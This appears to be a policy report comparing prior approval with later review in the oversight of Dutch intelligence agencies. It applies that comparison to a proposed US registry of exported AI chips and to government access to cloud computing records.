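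More than half of the 206 refusals involved an intrusion out of proportion to its purpose. The agencies often wanted to use their powers against people or companies that posed no threat themselves but might hold information about someone who did. A cloud provider with a suspicious customer would be in that position. The TIB allows the agencies to target such third parties in some cases, but far fewer than they would like.

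The agencies obtained approval for almost 70% of the refused requests after revising them, often by narrowing the operation. The remaining 60 refusals were 1.3% of all requests. About once a week, the TIB blocks an operation that the agencies and a minister wanted and that a supervisor reviewing it later would have seen only after it began.

One of the three refusals under the temporary act shows what a technical member can add. The MIVD asked for permission to hack a system but didn't describe the specific technical risks. The TIB already knew of such risks and refused, because without a description neither it nor the minister could judge whether the hack was proportionate.

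### No orders to stop

By December 2025, the CTIVD had never used its power to end an operation or have data deleted, though it had discussed its concerns with the agencies in a limited number of cases. It calls a binding order a last resort and says milder steps worked better because the agencies knew it could issue such an order.

That is plausible, since the threat of refused warrants also helped Britain's commissioners make MI5 repair its data system. But the CTIVD had been supervising nearly the whole act for only two months, and the agencies had barely used some of the powers. The CTIVD might also have issued no orders because it found little to object to or was too reluctant to act.

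The TIB's refusals are also much easier for outsiders to count than the CTIVD's conversations. If more oversight moves to the CTIVD, the public may know less about how often the agencies overstep the law, even if the supervision is good. The CTIVD could reduce this problem by publishing how many times it intervened informally and what the agencies changed as a result.

### An early review

The *Invoeringstoets Tijdelijke wet* (2025), the AIVD and MIVD's first review of the act, draws on interviews with the agencies' own staff. It reports that the act improved the agencies' view of hostile states and let them work faster. But the ministers, who sent the review to Parliament on 19 December 2025, concluded that the agencies had used the act too little to show whether it had made them more agile while keeping suitable safeguards.

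The TIB agreed that it was too early to judge but was less impressed by the results so far. Agencies must report results when they renew an operation, and the committee could not see the significant extra intelligence the agencies had hoped to get from hacks under the act. It also thought cable tapping had produced too little for the amount of data involved. The TIB's evidence is better than staff interviews because it comes from comparing what an agency promised with what it later reported. Still, intelligence work can take years to produce results, so weak early results don't prove that a power is useless.

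The Dutch figures also cannot show whether prior approval or later supervision works better. As the law changed, the war in Ukraine and other threats increased the agencies' work, and the AIVD cut back its legal checks. The act mostly covers operations against foreign states' hackers, which differ from investigations such as one into a local extremist group. Steps that no longer need approval have also disappeared from the TIB's statistics, so a change in its refusal rate may reflect only a change in the requests it reviews.

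The review did show how an exception can spread. The temporary act had exempted cyber investigations from the promise to filter out streaming traffic. The agencies found it impractical to run two collection systems, so they kept filtering for all investigations. The ministers then proposed to end this early filtering for all investigations, including those into terrorism, and to delete irrelevant data later. They agreed to wait until the lower house had debated the plan. In May 2026, members of an upper house committee asked how likely the risks of holding such data were and what harm they could do (Eerste Kamer, 2026).

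### The permanent law

In late August 2026 the government opened a public consultation on the *Wet bescherming nationale veiligheid door de inlichtingen- en veiligheidsdiensten*, a proposed law that would replace both acts. It would merge the TIB and the CTIVD into one body with separate divisions for approval, supervision and complaints. The agencies would have to keep records of how they used their powers and processed bulk data. A supervisor needs these records to reconstruct an operation it did not approve in advance.

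Both committees wanted the merger. A single body could use what its supervisors found in one operation when deciding on the next request, as Britain's commissioners can. It could also face the British objection that it reviews its own decisions. The separate divisions partly address that objection.

The CTIVD expects the permanent law to move more checks from before an operation to during it, and insists on having binding powers if that happens. Some politicians fear that oversight will weaken overall. Barbara Kathmann, an MP for Progressief Nederland, argued in a debate on 3 September that the government's new safeguards mostly restrict the overseers (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een commissiedebat*, 2026).

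The lower house expects to consider the bill in 2027, and the TIB expects the new law to take effect in the summer of 2028. The temporary act expires on 1 July 2028. If the new law is not in force by then and Parliament does not extend the temporary act, the agencies will again need the TIB's approval before they scan a system or follow a hacker to a new server.

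## How to weigh prior approval against later review

Economists have long studied whether a government should make companies follow safety rules before they act or pay for any harm afterwards. The choice between prior approval and later review is similar, so their arguments can help in deciding whether to check a government agency before or after it acts, allowing for the differences between agencies and companies.

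### Safety rules and lawsuits

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors for choosing between rules and lawsuits: whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) compares the precautions a company should take with those it takes when the only threat is a lawsuit. A company spends *x* on precautions, which lowers the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that would do harm *H*. The best spending for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)·*H*. If the only threat is a lawsuit, the company instead minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)·*u*·min(*H*, *W*), where *u* is the chance that someone sues and *W* is the value of everything the company owns. A company that could do $10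 million of harm, owns $4 million and has an even chance of escaping a lawsuit will therefore take only the precautions that would make sense for $2 million of harm.

A safety rule avoids this problem because the company must comply before it may operate. But the regulator in the model cannot see how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard for the average company. Safe companies then spend too much on precautions and dangerous ones too little. Rules therefore work better than lawsuits when companies are similarly dangerous, or when they could not pay damages or would probably not be sued. Lawsuits alone are best only when every victim would sue and every company could pay in full.

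In many cases between these extremes, using both prior approval and later review is best. The regulator can then set a more lenient rule than it would otherwise need, because fear of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous companies to do more than the rule requires.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found another reason to combine regulation with liability, which applies even if the company can pay and someone will certainly sue. Under negligence law, a company pays only if a court later decides that it took too little care, so it has to guess how much care the court will require. If it can predict this fairly well, a little extra care greatly reduces its risk of losing, and it may take more care than is worthwhile. If it can hardly predict this at all, extra care barely changes the odds, and it takes too little. A minimum rule corrects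 the second mistake but makes the first one worse. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) showed that the argument needs one mild extra assumption.

In their 1987 draft, Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering as an example of a technology so new that nobody could predict what courts would demand. Officials who monitor AI chips are in a similar position, because there are few precedents for what counts as a justified request. This is a reason to require some prior check in the early years and to relax it once overseers' decisions have clarified the limits.

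### Agencies do not pay like companies

An agency knows more about its own requests than any overseer does, which makes it like the company in Shavell's model. The government can also always afford to pay damages. But the officials who made the mistake usually don't pay, and a company can't sue if it never learns that an agency read its records. The chance of a lawsuit over secret monitoring is therefore close to zero, and both economic models favour a check in advance in that situation.

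Some legal scholars doubt that damages deter governments at all, because politicians care more about votes than money. Rosenthal (2007), in *A Theory of Governmental Damages Liability*, replied that damages do matter politically, because they use up money that elected officials wanted to spend on something else. He pointed out that legislatures keep passing laws to shield governments from lawsuits, which they would have little reason to do if the payments did not bother them. This is good evidence that politicians dislike paying damages, but weaker evidence that damages make junior officials more careful.

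Police searches are a closer comparison. Bar-Gill and Friedman (2012), in *Taking Warrants Seriously*, argued that later penalties do little to deter unlawful searches in the United States. Courts can exclude illegally obtained evidence, but judges mostly see suspects who were clearly guilty and are reluctant to free them. Victims rarely win damages, and the law is so vague that officers often cannot tell what it allows.

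Bar-Gill and Friedman wanted officers to get a warrant whenever there is time. A judge has less reason than a detective to favour a search, and having to explain a search makes an officer consider it more carefully. As evidence, they cited Pittsburgh, where a legal settlement required the police to report their searches in detail. Searches fell sharply, while crime rates barely changed. One city is weak evidence, but it suggests that an agency could get part of the benefit with little extra work by making its staff write down their reasons before each request, even if nobody has to approve it.

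### A comparison for one request

Suppose an agency asks cloud providers for customers' records. Most requests are justified, but a few are not, meaning that an overseer who knew all the facts would refuse them. The value of each kind of check, per request, is roughly:

Prior approval: *q·h·a* − cost of approval

Later review: *q·h*·[*d* + (1 − *d*)·*k·r·s*] − cost of review

- *q* is the share of requests that are unjustified, and *h* is the harm each of them does.
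- *a* is the share of unjustified requests that prior approval stops.
- *d* is the share that the agency never makes because it fears a later review.
- *k* is the share of requests that the reviewer samples.
- *r* is the chance that the reviewer recognises an unjustified request in the sample.
- *s* is the part of the harm that can still be undone.

In this invented example, *q* is 2% and *h* is 100, so the average request carries an expected harm of 2. Prior approval stops half of the unjustified requests (*a* = 0.5) and imposes a burden of 0.3 per request, so its net benefit per request is 1.00 − 0.30 = 0.70.

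For later review, let *d* = 0.3, *k* = 0.1, *r* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.9, with a cost of 0.05. Deterrence prevents 30% of the harm, and the reviewer finds and undoes another 5%. Together they save 0.70, which leaves 0.65 after costs. Each later row of the table changes only one of these starting numbers:

| Invented case | Prior approval | Later review |
|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 0.70 | 0.65 |
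| The harm cannot be undone (*s* = 0) | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| The harm is small (*h* = 5) | −0.25 | −0.015 |
| Review deters nobody (*d* = 0) | 0.70 | 0.09 |

The gap in the first row is too small to decide between prior approval and later review. Review would be the better option if it deterred 33% of unjustified requests instead of 30%.

Real values are hard to find. A refusal rate does not reveal *a*. Bar-Gill and Friedman note that a judge who approves nearly everything may be careless, or may be so strict that the agency sends only strong cases. The Dutch approval committee permanently blocked 1.3% of requests in 2025. If its decisions were right, that figure roughly estimates *q* times *a*, but it leaves out requests that the agencies never made because they expected a refusal.

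### What changes the answer

**Reversibility.** Setting *s* to zero lowers the value of later review by only 0.10, because a reviewer who samples one request in ten undoes very little harm. Reversibility matters far more when the reviewer checks every request. If full checking costs ten times as much, or 0.50 per request, later review is worth 1.11 (well above prior approval) when 90% of the harm can be undone, but only 0.10 when none can.

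Competition authorities face the same problem when they decide whether to block a merger or wait to see its effects. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2011), in *Ex ante or ex post competition policy?*, note that waiting gives the authority better information, but consumers may suffer in the meantime and the authority must then undo the merger. Bocconi University's summary of their later work recommends control in advance for digital markets, where uncertainty and the cost of reversal are high.

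For compute data, *s* is close to zero once a trade secret or model weights have leaked. Where deletion would still help, *s* is lower if the reviewer cannot order it. For example, the NSA kept collecting phone records for 22 months after the US privacy board recommended ending the programme.

If the harm *h* falls to 5, the expected harm of a request is only 0.1, less than the 0.3 that prior approval costs, so prior approval loses money. Later review also loses money, but much less. With the other starting numbers unchanged, neither check pays for itself if *h* is below about 7. Later review is better when *h* is between 7 and about 84, and prior approval is better above that. An agency could therefore reasonably use different checks for a customer's monthly total of chip hours and for its model weights.

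**Deterrence** (*d*) matters most to the value of later review. Without it, review is worth only 0.09, because nearly all requests go unexamined and the reviewer undoes only about 7% of the harm. *d* is also the hardest number to measure, since nobody can count the requests officials decided not to make.

*d* also depends on the other numbers. If a government samples fewer requests to save money, officials will soon notice and *d* will fall. The penalty can be something other than a fine. MI5, for example, repaired its data system under the threat that judges would refuse its warrants.

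**Volume.** An approver has to read every request, while a reviewer can choose a sample. For 10,000 requests a year, approval would cost 3,000 and review 500. INTOSAI's *The Lima Declaration* (1977), a statement of principles by the international organisation of state auditors, takes a similar view. It accepts that checking spending in advance can prevent damage, but warns that this creates too much work. It calls later audits indispensable and expects auditors to rely on samples.

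If the number of requests grows and the budget doesn't, approvers have less time for each one, and *a* falls. At *a* = 0.3, prior approval would be worth only 0.30. If there are very few requests, the cost of an approval body per request is high. The Australian government objected to a new panel for about nine hacking warrants a year for this reason.

Later review can cost more than prior approval. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2026), control in advance is cheaper and easier for mergers, although it relies on predictions that may be wrong. Breaking up a merged company takes much more work than reviewing record requests, which mostly means reading files. The cost of review in the formula should therefore include the work of fixing any problems the review finds.

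### What the formula leaves out

Waiting for approval can do more harm in an emergency than in a routine case. A two-day wait for a routine usage record may do no harm, while a two-hour wait during a theft of model weights could make the request pointless. Bar-Gill and Friedman exempt emergencies from their warrant rule for this reason. They add that phone and video calls have made many warrants quick to obtain, so an agency should have to show that it had no time to ask.

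**Candour.** The formula uses the same *a* for all unjustified requests, but an approver can more easily stop a careless request than one that hides the facts. Four judges approved surveillance of Carter Page on applications that left out important information. If the most harmful requests are also the most misleading, *q·h·a* overstates the value of prior approval. *Ex Ante Regulation of Computer Search and Seizure*, a law review article, argues that judges often make mistakes when they hear only one side and decide in advance how the police should search a computer. That criticism is more about a warrant's conditions than the decision to grant it, but both depend on what the applicant chooses to tell the judge.

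Under the formula, enough convenience for the agency can outweigh any intrusion. Many people reject that calculation for basic rights, and constitutions rule it out. Rosenthal thinks ordinary politics is often enough to make governments careful about accidents, but does not think so about constitutional rights, because the Constitution does not leave their enforcement to politicians. A government should therefore first ask whether the law requires prior approval, and use the formula only where it has a choice.

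The formula compares approval and review as alternatives, but an oversight system can use both. With the starting numbers, approval alone is worth 0.70. Adding review would raise the value to 1.00 if the two checks worked independently, so that approval stopped half of the unjustified requests that fear of review had not already deterred. If approval would have stopped every request that review deters, adding review raises the value to only 0.72. The gain is greatest when the checks catch different mistakes, for example when a judge rules on the reasons for a request and an inspector looks at what the agency did with the data.

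Each check can also weaken the other. INTOSAI warns that prior approval blurs responsibility, since an official can later blame whoever approved the decision. The same law review article similarly objects that detailed conditions in warrants lead courts to ask whether the police followed the conditions, so the courts never develop a standard for what is reasonable.

Separate bodies may reduce this risk. *The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) models a company that can bribe its inspectors. If one body checks the company both before and after an accident, it can build a lasting corrupt relationship with the company. If there are two bodies, the first has to worry that the second will expose the deal. Judges are unlikely to take bribes from an intelligence agency, so the model applies only loosely. The milder objection to IPCO, that it reviews its own decisions,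 still stands. But a single body can use its inspectors' findings when it considers the next request, a benefit the model leaves out.

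## Creating a registry of AI chips

Prior approval and later review are easiest to compare when an agency makes the same kind of request many times. But a government creates a chip registry only once, and that decision covers every chip owner. As of December 2026, the US Congress is close to authorising such a registry through the Chip Security Act, a bill against chip smuggling.

### The power to keep a record

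Most of the bill concerns location checks and similar protections for exported chips, but a shorter provision would let the Commerce Secretary keep a registry. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a version that the Michigan Republican filed in June, would let the Secretary record each chip's location and current end user. The Secretary could demand information for the registry from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips.

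Suppose a data centre in Malaysia buys 2,000 chips through a reseller in Singapore. BIS, acting for the Secretary, could ask NVIDIA for the serial numbers, the reseller for the buyer's name, and the data centre's security firm whether the chips are still there. The 2025 House bill was narrower and let the Secretary demand this information only from holders of export licences, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises bills. The wider power makes sense because chips often become hard to trace after a resale, but it also covers firms that never applied for a licence.

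Nobody outside the government has to approve the record or any demand for information. Huizenga's text also sets no expiry date for the record, doesn't limit how long Commerce may keep an entry and doesn't list the agencies that may consult it. The text does apply the confidentiality rules of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which keep much licensing information from the public but not from congressional committees.

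The text also adopts that Act's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to consult the public on new rules and lets people challenge unreasonable ones in court. Huizenga restores public consultation for the rules on location checks, but not for the record. A company challenging the record as excessive would probably have to show that the Secretary had violated the Constitution or clearly gone beyond what the law allows.

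The bill's exclusion of chips inside the United States is weaker than it appears. The bill does not direct the Secretary to apply its requirements to those chips, but it does not ban this outright, and the Secretary keeps any powers that other laws provide. In practice, the limit on demands for information matters more, because the Secretary can demand information only about chips going abroad.

The text doesn't define "end-user" either. In export rules the term normally means whoever receives and uses the goods abroad, so for a rented chip it would probably mean the cloud operator. If BIS also counted the operator's customers, entries might change every hour and the registry would become a log of who was using the chips.

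### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by voice vote on 26 March 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers.

The Act's supporters then turned to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence bill. The government technology news site MeriTalk reported that the House passed its version on 22 July. Senator Jim Banks' news item *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) said that month that the Senate's main package of amendments would include their bill and two other chip bills. *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that all three were in the Senate's version by late August, despite opposition from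 the White House and the technology industry.

On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed the measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval needed to add them to the defense bill and that negotiators would release the final text within days. As of 5 December, the Act was not yet law, and its final wording could differ from Huizenga's.

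### Registries for other purposes

Some researchers want registries that cover much more than exports. Sastry and colleagues discussed an international registry to which chip makers and sellers would report every transfer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposed a global registry as part of a "Compute Pause Button", a system for stopping training runs above an agreed size. The registry would track chips from the factory to the user and include identity checks on buyers.

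A registry meant to support a pause would have to cover the United States, where several leading developers train their models. Congress could create one by extending the export record to domestic chips. Some people would welcome that, but it would be a different policy from catching smugglers and would need its own debate.

### The register of company owners

The United States has recently tried to build a large ownership register. In January 2021 Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, part of a defence bill, to stop criminals from hiding behind shell companies. Companies had to tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) who controlled them or owned at least 25% of them. FinCEN expected reports from about 32 million existing companies.

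Congress also set the conditions for access to the data. A federal agency doing national security, intelligence or law enforcement work must only certify that the information will further that work. State and local police need a court's authorisation. A bank checking a corporate customer needs that customer's consent. The FBI faces a lighter check than a county sheriff, perhaps because supervising a few federal agencies is easier than supervising thousands of local ones.

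| | Company-ownership register | Chip record in Huizenga's text |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Companies, with 23 kinds exempt | Anyone in the export supply chain whom the Secretary asks |
| Who can look | Listed users, each with its own condition | No list |
| How long entries stay | At least five years after a company closes | No limit |
| Checks on use | Request records and yearly audits by agencies | None specific to the record |

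Small-business groups and others challenged the law in court. In March 2024 a federal judge in Alabama ruled that Congress had no power to pass it, because forming a company is not in itself commerce. That December a judge in Texas blocked the law nationwide, four weeks before most companies had to report. The Supreme Court lifted his order in January 2025, but a second Texas order kept reporting voluntary until 18 February. A federal appeals court reversed the Alabama ruling in December 2025 and upheld the law.

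By then the victory had little practical effect. In March 2025 the Treasury had exempted all domestic companies, more than 99% of those the register was meant to cover, saying it wanted to reduce the burden on small businesses. Congress had let the Treasury add exemptions, so the administration didn't need a new vote. The new rule ended the duty to report but did not require FinCEN to delete the millions of reports it already held.

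A registry of exported chips would be easier to defend under the Constitution, which expressly gives Congress power over foreign trade. It would also burden far fewer companies. But Huizenga's text permits a record without requiring one, so the Secretary could leave the registry empty. A vote in Congress can prevent an agency from creating a registry on its own, but may not ensure that the agency maintains one.

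### Public registers in Europe

A 2018 EU directive required member states to let any member of the public see who owned companies. Luxembourg opened such a register in 2019, and a company called Sovim and the owner of another company each challenged the public access in court. On 22 November 2022, in *WM and Sovim v Luxembourg Business Registers*, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the requirement for public access. It accepted that fighting money laundering could justify serious intrusions on privacy, but found that opening the data to everybody went further than necessary. Authorities kept their access, and the court recognised that journalists and campaign groups working on money laundering could have a legitimate interest in the data.

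The ruling protects individuals, so it would not directly protect a company that wanted to hide how many chips it owned. It is more relevant to the owners and directors whose names a registry might contain. The court also observed that once personal data are public, people can copy and spread them, and those affected have almost no defence against misuse. Luxembourg's register had been open for more than three years when the court ruled. A government can avoid that problem by deciding who may see a registry before it collects any data.

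### Why a judge is the wrong approver

Legislators deciding whether to create a registry of AI chips must weigh the value of knowing where every exported chip is against the cost to companies and the risk of a leak. This is a policy choice for which voters can hold them responsible. It differs from a judge's decision on a wiretap application, which depends on whether the evidence about one person justifies the intrusion, because a proposed registry involves no suspect and no evidence about any particular owner.

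Judges can approve whole programmes, as the US surveillance court did with phone records, but that court heard only the government's side, partly because the programme was secret. A chip registry is public from the start, so chip makers, cloud companies and privacy groups can argue about it in Congress. Judges are more useful once the registry exists, when an official wants to examine a particular company or a company claims that the government has exceeded its powers.

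An early check is still worthwhile because the decision is hard to reverse. An agency can stop collecting data in a day, but it can't recall copies that were stolen or sent to other agencies or allied governments. A list of where the best chips are would be valuable to thieves and foreign militaries. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China read the email of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department would hold this registry.

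### The Paperwork Reduction Act

The Paperwork Reduction Act, which Congress passed in 1980 and rewrote in 1995, already provides one prior check. A federal agency must get approval from the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, before it puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies.

The agency first publishes its plan to collect the information and takes comments for 60 days. It then sends the plan to OIRA, which normally has 60 days to decide, and the public can comment again during that time. OIRA considers whether the agency needs the information, whether it will be useful and how much work providing it will take. An approval lasts at most three years, and the agency must return to OIRA before making any substantial change. The government can't punish anyone for ignoring a request for information that lacks a valid approval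 number.

The Paperwork Reduction Act applies to BIS, which already obtains OIRA's approval for its export licence forms. The 2018 export law exempts BIS from the Administrative Procedure Act but not from the Paperwork Reduction Act. BIS also couldn't avoid the requirement by questioning only the few companies that design AI chips, because OIRA's regulations presume that questions to most of an industry reach at least ten people, the Act's threshold. But the Act does not cover intelligence activities or investigations of specific companies. BIS would therefore need approval to build the registry, but not to question one reseller it suspected of smuggling.

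Public comment improved the form for FinCEN's ownership register, though it made the register more demanding rather than more private. The draft form of January 2023 would have let companies state that they couldn't identify an owner. Members of Congress and transparency groups objected that this would let shell companies avoid the law, and FinCEN removed the option before the register opened.

The Act's review comes at the right time for overseeing a chip registry, but OIRA is the wrong office to conduct it. OIRA can block BIS, so its approval of the programme is binding, and that approval expires. But both offices work for the President, and OIRA is unlikely to refuse a registry that the White House wants. It also mainly considers paperwork and usefulness, and may not look closely at who else could see the data.

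### What Congress could add

Congress would decide on the registry by passing the bill, but attaching it to the defence bill makes this a weak check. Faisal notes that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. A member who supports location checks but opposes the registry will probably have no chance to vote on the two separately. More precise wording would partly make up for this by stating what the record is for, which agencies may use it and when Commerce must delete entries.

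A privacy assessment before the registry opens would test whether each piece of data is necessary. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, has said that the government should be able to tell which country an exported chip goes to. That purpose alone doesn't require a street address or the end user's identity. BIS has a reason to want both, since it also restricts sales to Chinese-owned companies in other countries, but an assessment would require BIS to explain that reason in writing.

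The E-Government Act of 2002 already requires US agencies to conduct such assessments for systems that identify individuals. However, each agency assesses its own plan, and the assessment doesn't have to cover trade secrets. Courts have also made the requirement hard to enforce. In 2019 a federal appeals court ordered the dismissal of a suit by the privacy group EPIC over the census, because EPIC could not show that the missing assessments had harmed its members. In the EU, governments must consult an independent data protection authority while preparing a law that affects personal data. The authority's opinion isn't binding, but legislators can read it before they vote. The EU approach would be a better model for the chip registry if the adviser also considered commercial secrets.

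An expiry date would make Congress revisit the decision. Huizenga's text already requires Commerce to assess the location checks two years after the bill becomes law and then every year for three years. Congress could apply that schedule to the registry and assign the assessments to its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office, which doesn't answer to the Secretary. The office could count how many smuggling cases began with a registry entry and how many of those BIS would have found anyway, much as the US privacy board did with terrorism cases and phone records.

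Australia planned to renew its hacking powers while putting off the safeguards. To avoid a similar renewal of the registry, Congress could require the auditors to report a year before the registry expires and Commerce to publish a reply before any extension. Congress would also have to order Commerce to delete the data if the power to collect it lapses, since otherwise only new collection would end.

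### No registry, or a tougher one

Some opponents doubt that chip tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said NVIDIA staff had told him the company could track its chips. The staff put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not comment. However, NVIDIA now requires foreign neoclouds to prove where their chips are, which supports Foster's account. A basic registry is even easier because it can begin with serial numbers and invoices.

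A better objection is that the government need not hold the data. NVIDIA and the large cloud companies could keep chip location records and answer specific requests, as phone companies did with call records after 2015. That would avoid creating a single target for hackers. The arrangement would work well for chips that stay with a large, cooperative owner, but badly for the small resellers through whom smuggled chips often pass, since a smuggler will not keep honest records for BIS to request. As a reasonable compromise, the government could record sales and resales but leave routine location readings with the companies.

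The bill's record power would let Commerce list the location and user of every exported chip, including those that never went missing. Some of the bill's supporters play down the effect on privacy. The Washington Examiner published an argument that the bill protects privacy because companies would only have to detect and report possible diversions. That fairly describes a location check based on response times, but not the record power.

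Other critics think the bill is too easy to evade. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes a case in which the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels from one machine to another. A registry based on paperwork would have listed those servers as present. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that the bill allows "periodic" inspections and does not require surprise ones, so owners could rearrange their stock before the inspectors came. These weaknesses are a good reason to combine the registry with unannounced visits and cryptographic checks of the chips. The registry still helps, because inspectors need to know how many chips there should be to notice that some are missing.

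Rehman also thinks the bill's deadlines are far too long, given how fast AI is developing. Commerce would have a year to issue its final rule on location checks. The bill sets no deadline for the registry, and the Paperwork Reduction Act process would take about four months. BIS could complete that process and a privacy assessment while it writes the location rule, so neither needs to delay the registry beyond the year Commerce already has.

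## Government access to chip and cloud records

An agency can use a registry to find out where 10,000 chips are, but not whether anyone has trained a model on them. It needs usage records to learn that, and cloud companies hold most of them. Some of these records reveal little more than a phone bill does, while others come close to revealing the model.

### What one invoice reveals

A simple formula gives the amount of computing in a job:

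compute = peak speed × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform in a second. Utilization is the share of that speed the job achieves, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of NVIDIA's H100 on the 16-bit numbers that developers often use in training, and the job reaches 40% of that speed. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is:

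10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 × 10,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

An invoice wouldn't normally state the utilization, but an official wouldn't need it. The total would be 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations at 20% utilization and 4.7 × 10²⁵ at 60%, both above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The chip type, quantity and dates are therefore enough to show that a customer could have trained a large model.

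Cloud records can show that a customer rented enough chips for 90 days to train a model, but not that the customer trained one, because the same chips could have been running a chatbot. Hourly logs would help distinguish the two, since a training run tends to keep its chips busy day and night, while a chatbot's load rises and falls with its users' waking hours. The logs would also show when a training run crashed and when it ended, which would be useful information to a competitor.

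A customer can also split a job across clouds. With 2,000 chips at each of five clouds, the run in the example would appear as five jobs of 6.2 × 10²⁴ operations, each below the EU's threshold. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025), a law review article on the constitutional limits of such monitoring, lists splitting among the ways to evade a reporting threshold. To detect the split, someone has to add up the records from all five clouds under one verified name.

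### Reports from cloud providers

Avellar and Grunewald propose twice-yearly reports that would give BIS each customer's total. They rate audits of these figures as moderately effective and relatively invasive, and no export control system uses such audits yet. BIS already requires reports every six months from Data Center Validated End Users, which are foreign data centres it has approved in advance to receive chips. These data centres must also keep inventory logs.

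The US government came closest to a general rule for clouds in January 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. President Trump had directed this in an order he signed in January 2021. According to the law firm Fenwick's summary, *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, providers would have collected names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. They would also have checked foreign owners with a stake of 25% or more. If a provider couldn't verify a customer, it would have had to take further steps, such as monitoring or closing the account.

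A second part of the proposal came from President Biden's AI order of October 2023. A provider that knew a foreign customer was training a large model would have had to report the run and the customer's details if the model could help with malicious cyber activity. BIS's examples of such activity included denial-of-service attacks and generating misinformation. The draft let the Commerce Secretary decide which models were capable enough to count. Lu objects that a provider can't judge a model's capabilities from usage figures alone, so the duty might lead it to look at the customer's data.

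President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. The identity checks are based on an earlier Trump order, but BIS does not appear to have made them final. Lu still called the rule a draft in late 2025, and Avellar and Grunewald described cloud access in 2026 as something export rules might cover one day.

The internet infrastructure group i2Coalition (2024) said the draft would harm companies, their users' privacy and ultimately national security. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology think tank ITIF, shared the government's goal but called the proposed measures ineffective. A customer can indeed use stolen documents or a shell company, or buy an account that somebody else has already verified. But these tricks work better against a check on names than against a check on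 quantities, because a customer who needs 10,000 chips still has to rent them from someone, even under a false name.

### What customers give up by using a cloud

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment limits which chip and cloud records an agency may read without a judge's approval. Under the third-party doctrine, the amendment generally doesn't protect information people hand over to a business. The Supreme Court developed the doctrine in *United States v. Miller* (1976), on a bank's copies of cheques and deposit slips, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), on the phone numbers a person dials. A cloud provider's invoices look similar to these bank and phone records.

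In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine to records of the cell towers a suspect's phone had used, so the police needed a warrant. Seven days of these records gave a detailed picture of where he had been, and he had not really chosen to share them, since hardly anyone can live a normal life without a phone.

The Supreme Court extended that reasoning on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*, which concerned a credit union robbery in Virginia. The police had a warrant ordering Google to produce data on every phone within 150 metres of the building around the time of the crime. Google's Location History service recorded each phone's position about every two minutes, to within roughly 20 metres. Google first supplied anonymous data on 19 phones, then two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally the names of three people. One was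 Okello Chatrie, whom a grand jury later charged with the robbery.

The government argued that obtaining only two hours of data was not a search, and that users had chosen to turn the service on. The Court rejected both arguments by six votes to three. Five justices held that the amount of data makes no difference, and that people do not give up their privacy by using ordinary features of a phone. The sixth, Neil Gorsuch, reached the same result by treating the data as Chatrie's property. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was adequate.

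Nobody knows yet how far the *Chatrie* ruling extends beyond location data. In *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), WilmerHale, a law firm that filed a brief in the case for neither side, expects courts to protect stored material more readily if users treat it as their own or if it reveals their personal activities. Justice Samuel Alito warned in dissent that Amazon purchases could be next. Some courts have been less protective. The lawyer Fallon notes that Pennsylvania's highest court decided in 2025, before *Chatrie*, that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. That decision may no longer hold.

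A total of chip hours seems much closer to a bank record than to a record of a phone's movements, because it describes a business purchase and people don't need to rent 10,000 chips to take part in modern life. An agency can therefore probably read totals without a warrant. It is less certain that an agency can read hourly logs without one, especially for an individual researcher whose logs show when she works and on what scale.

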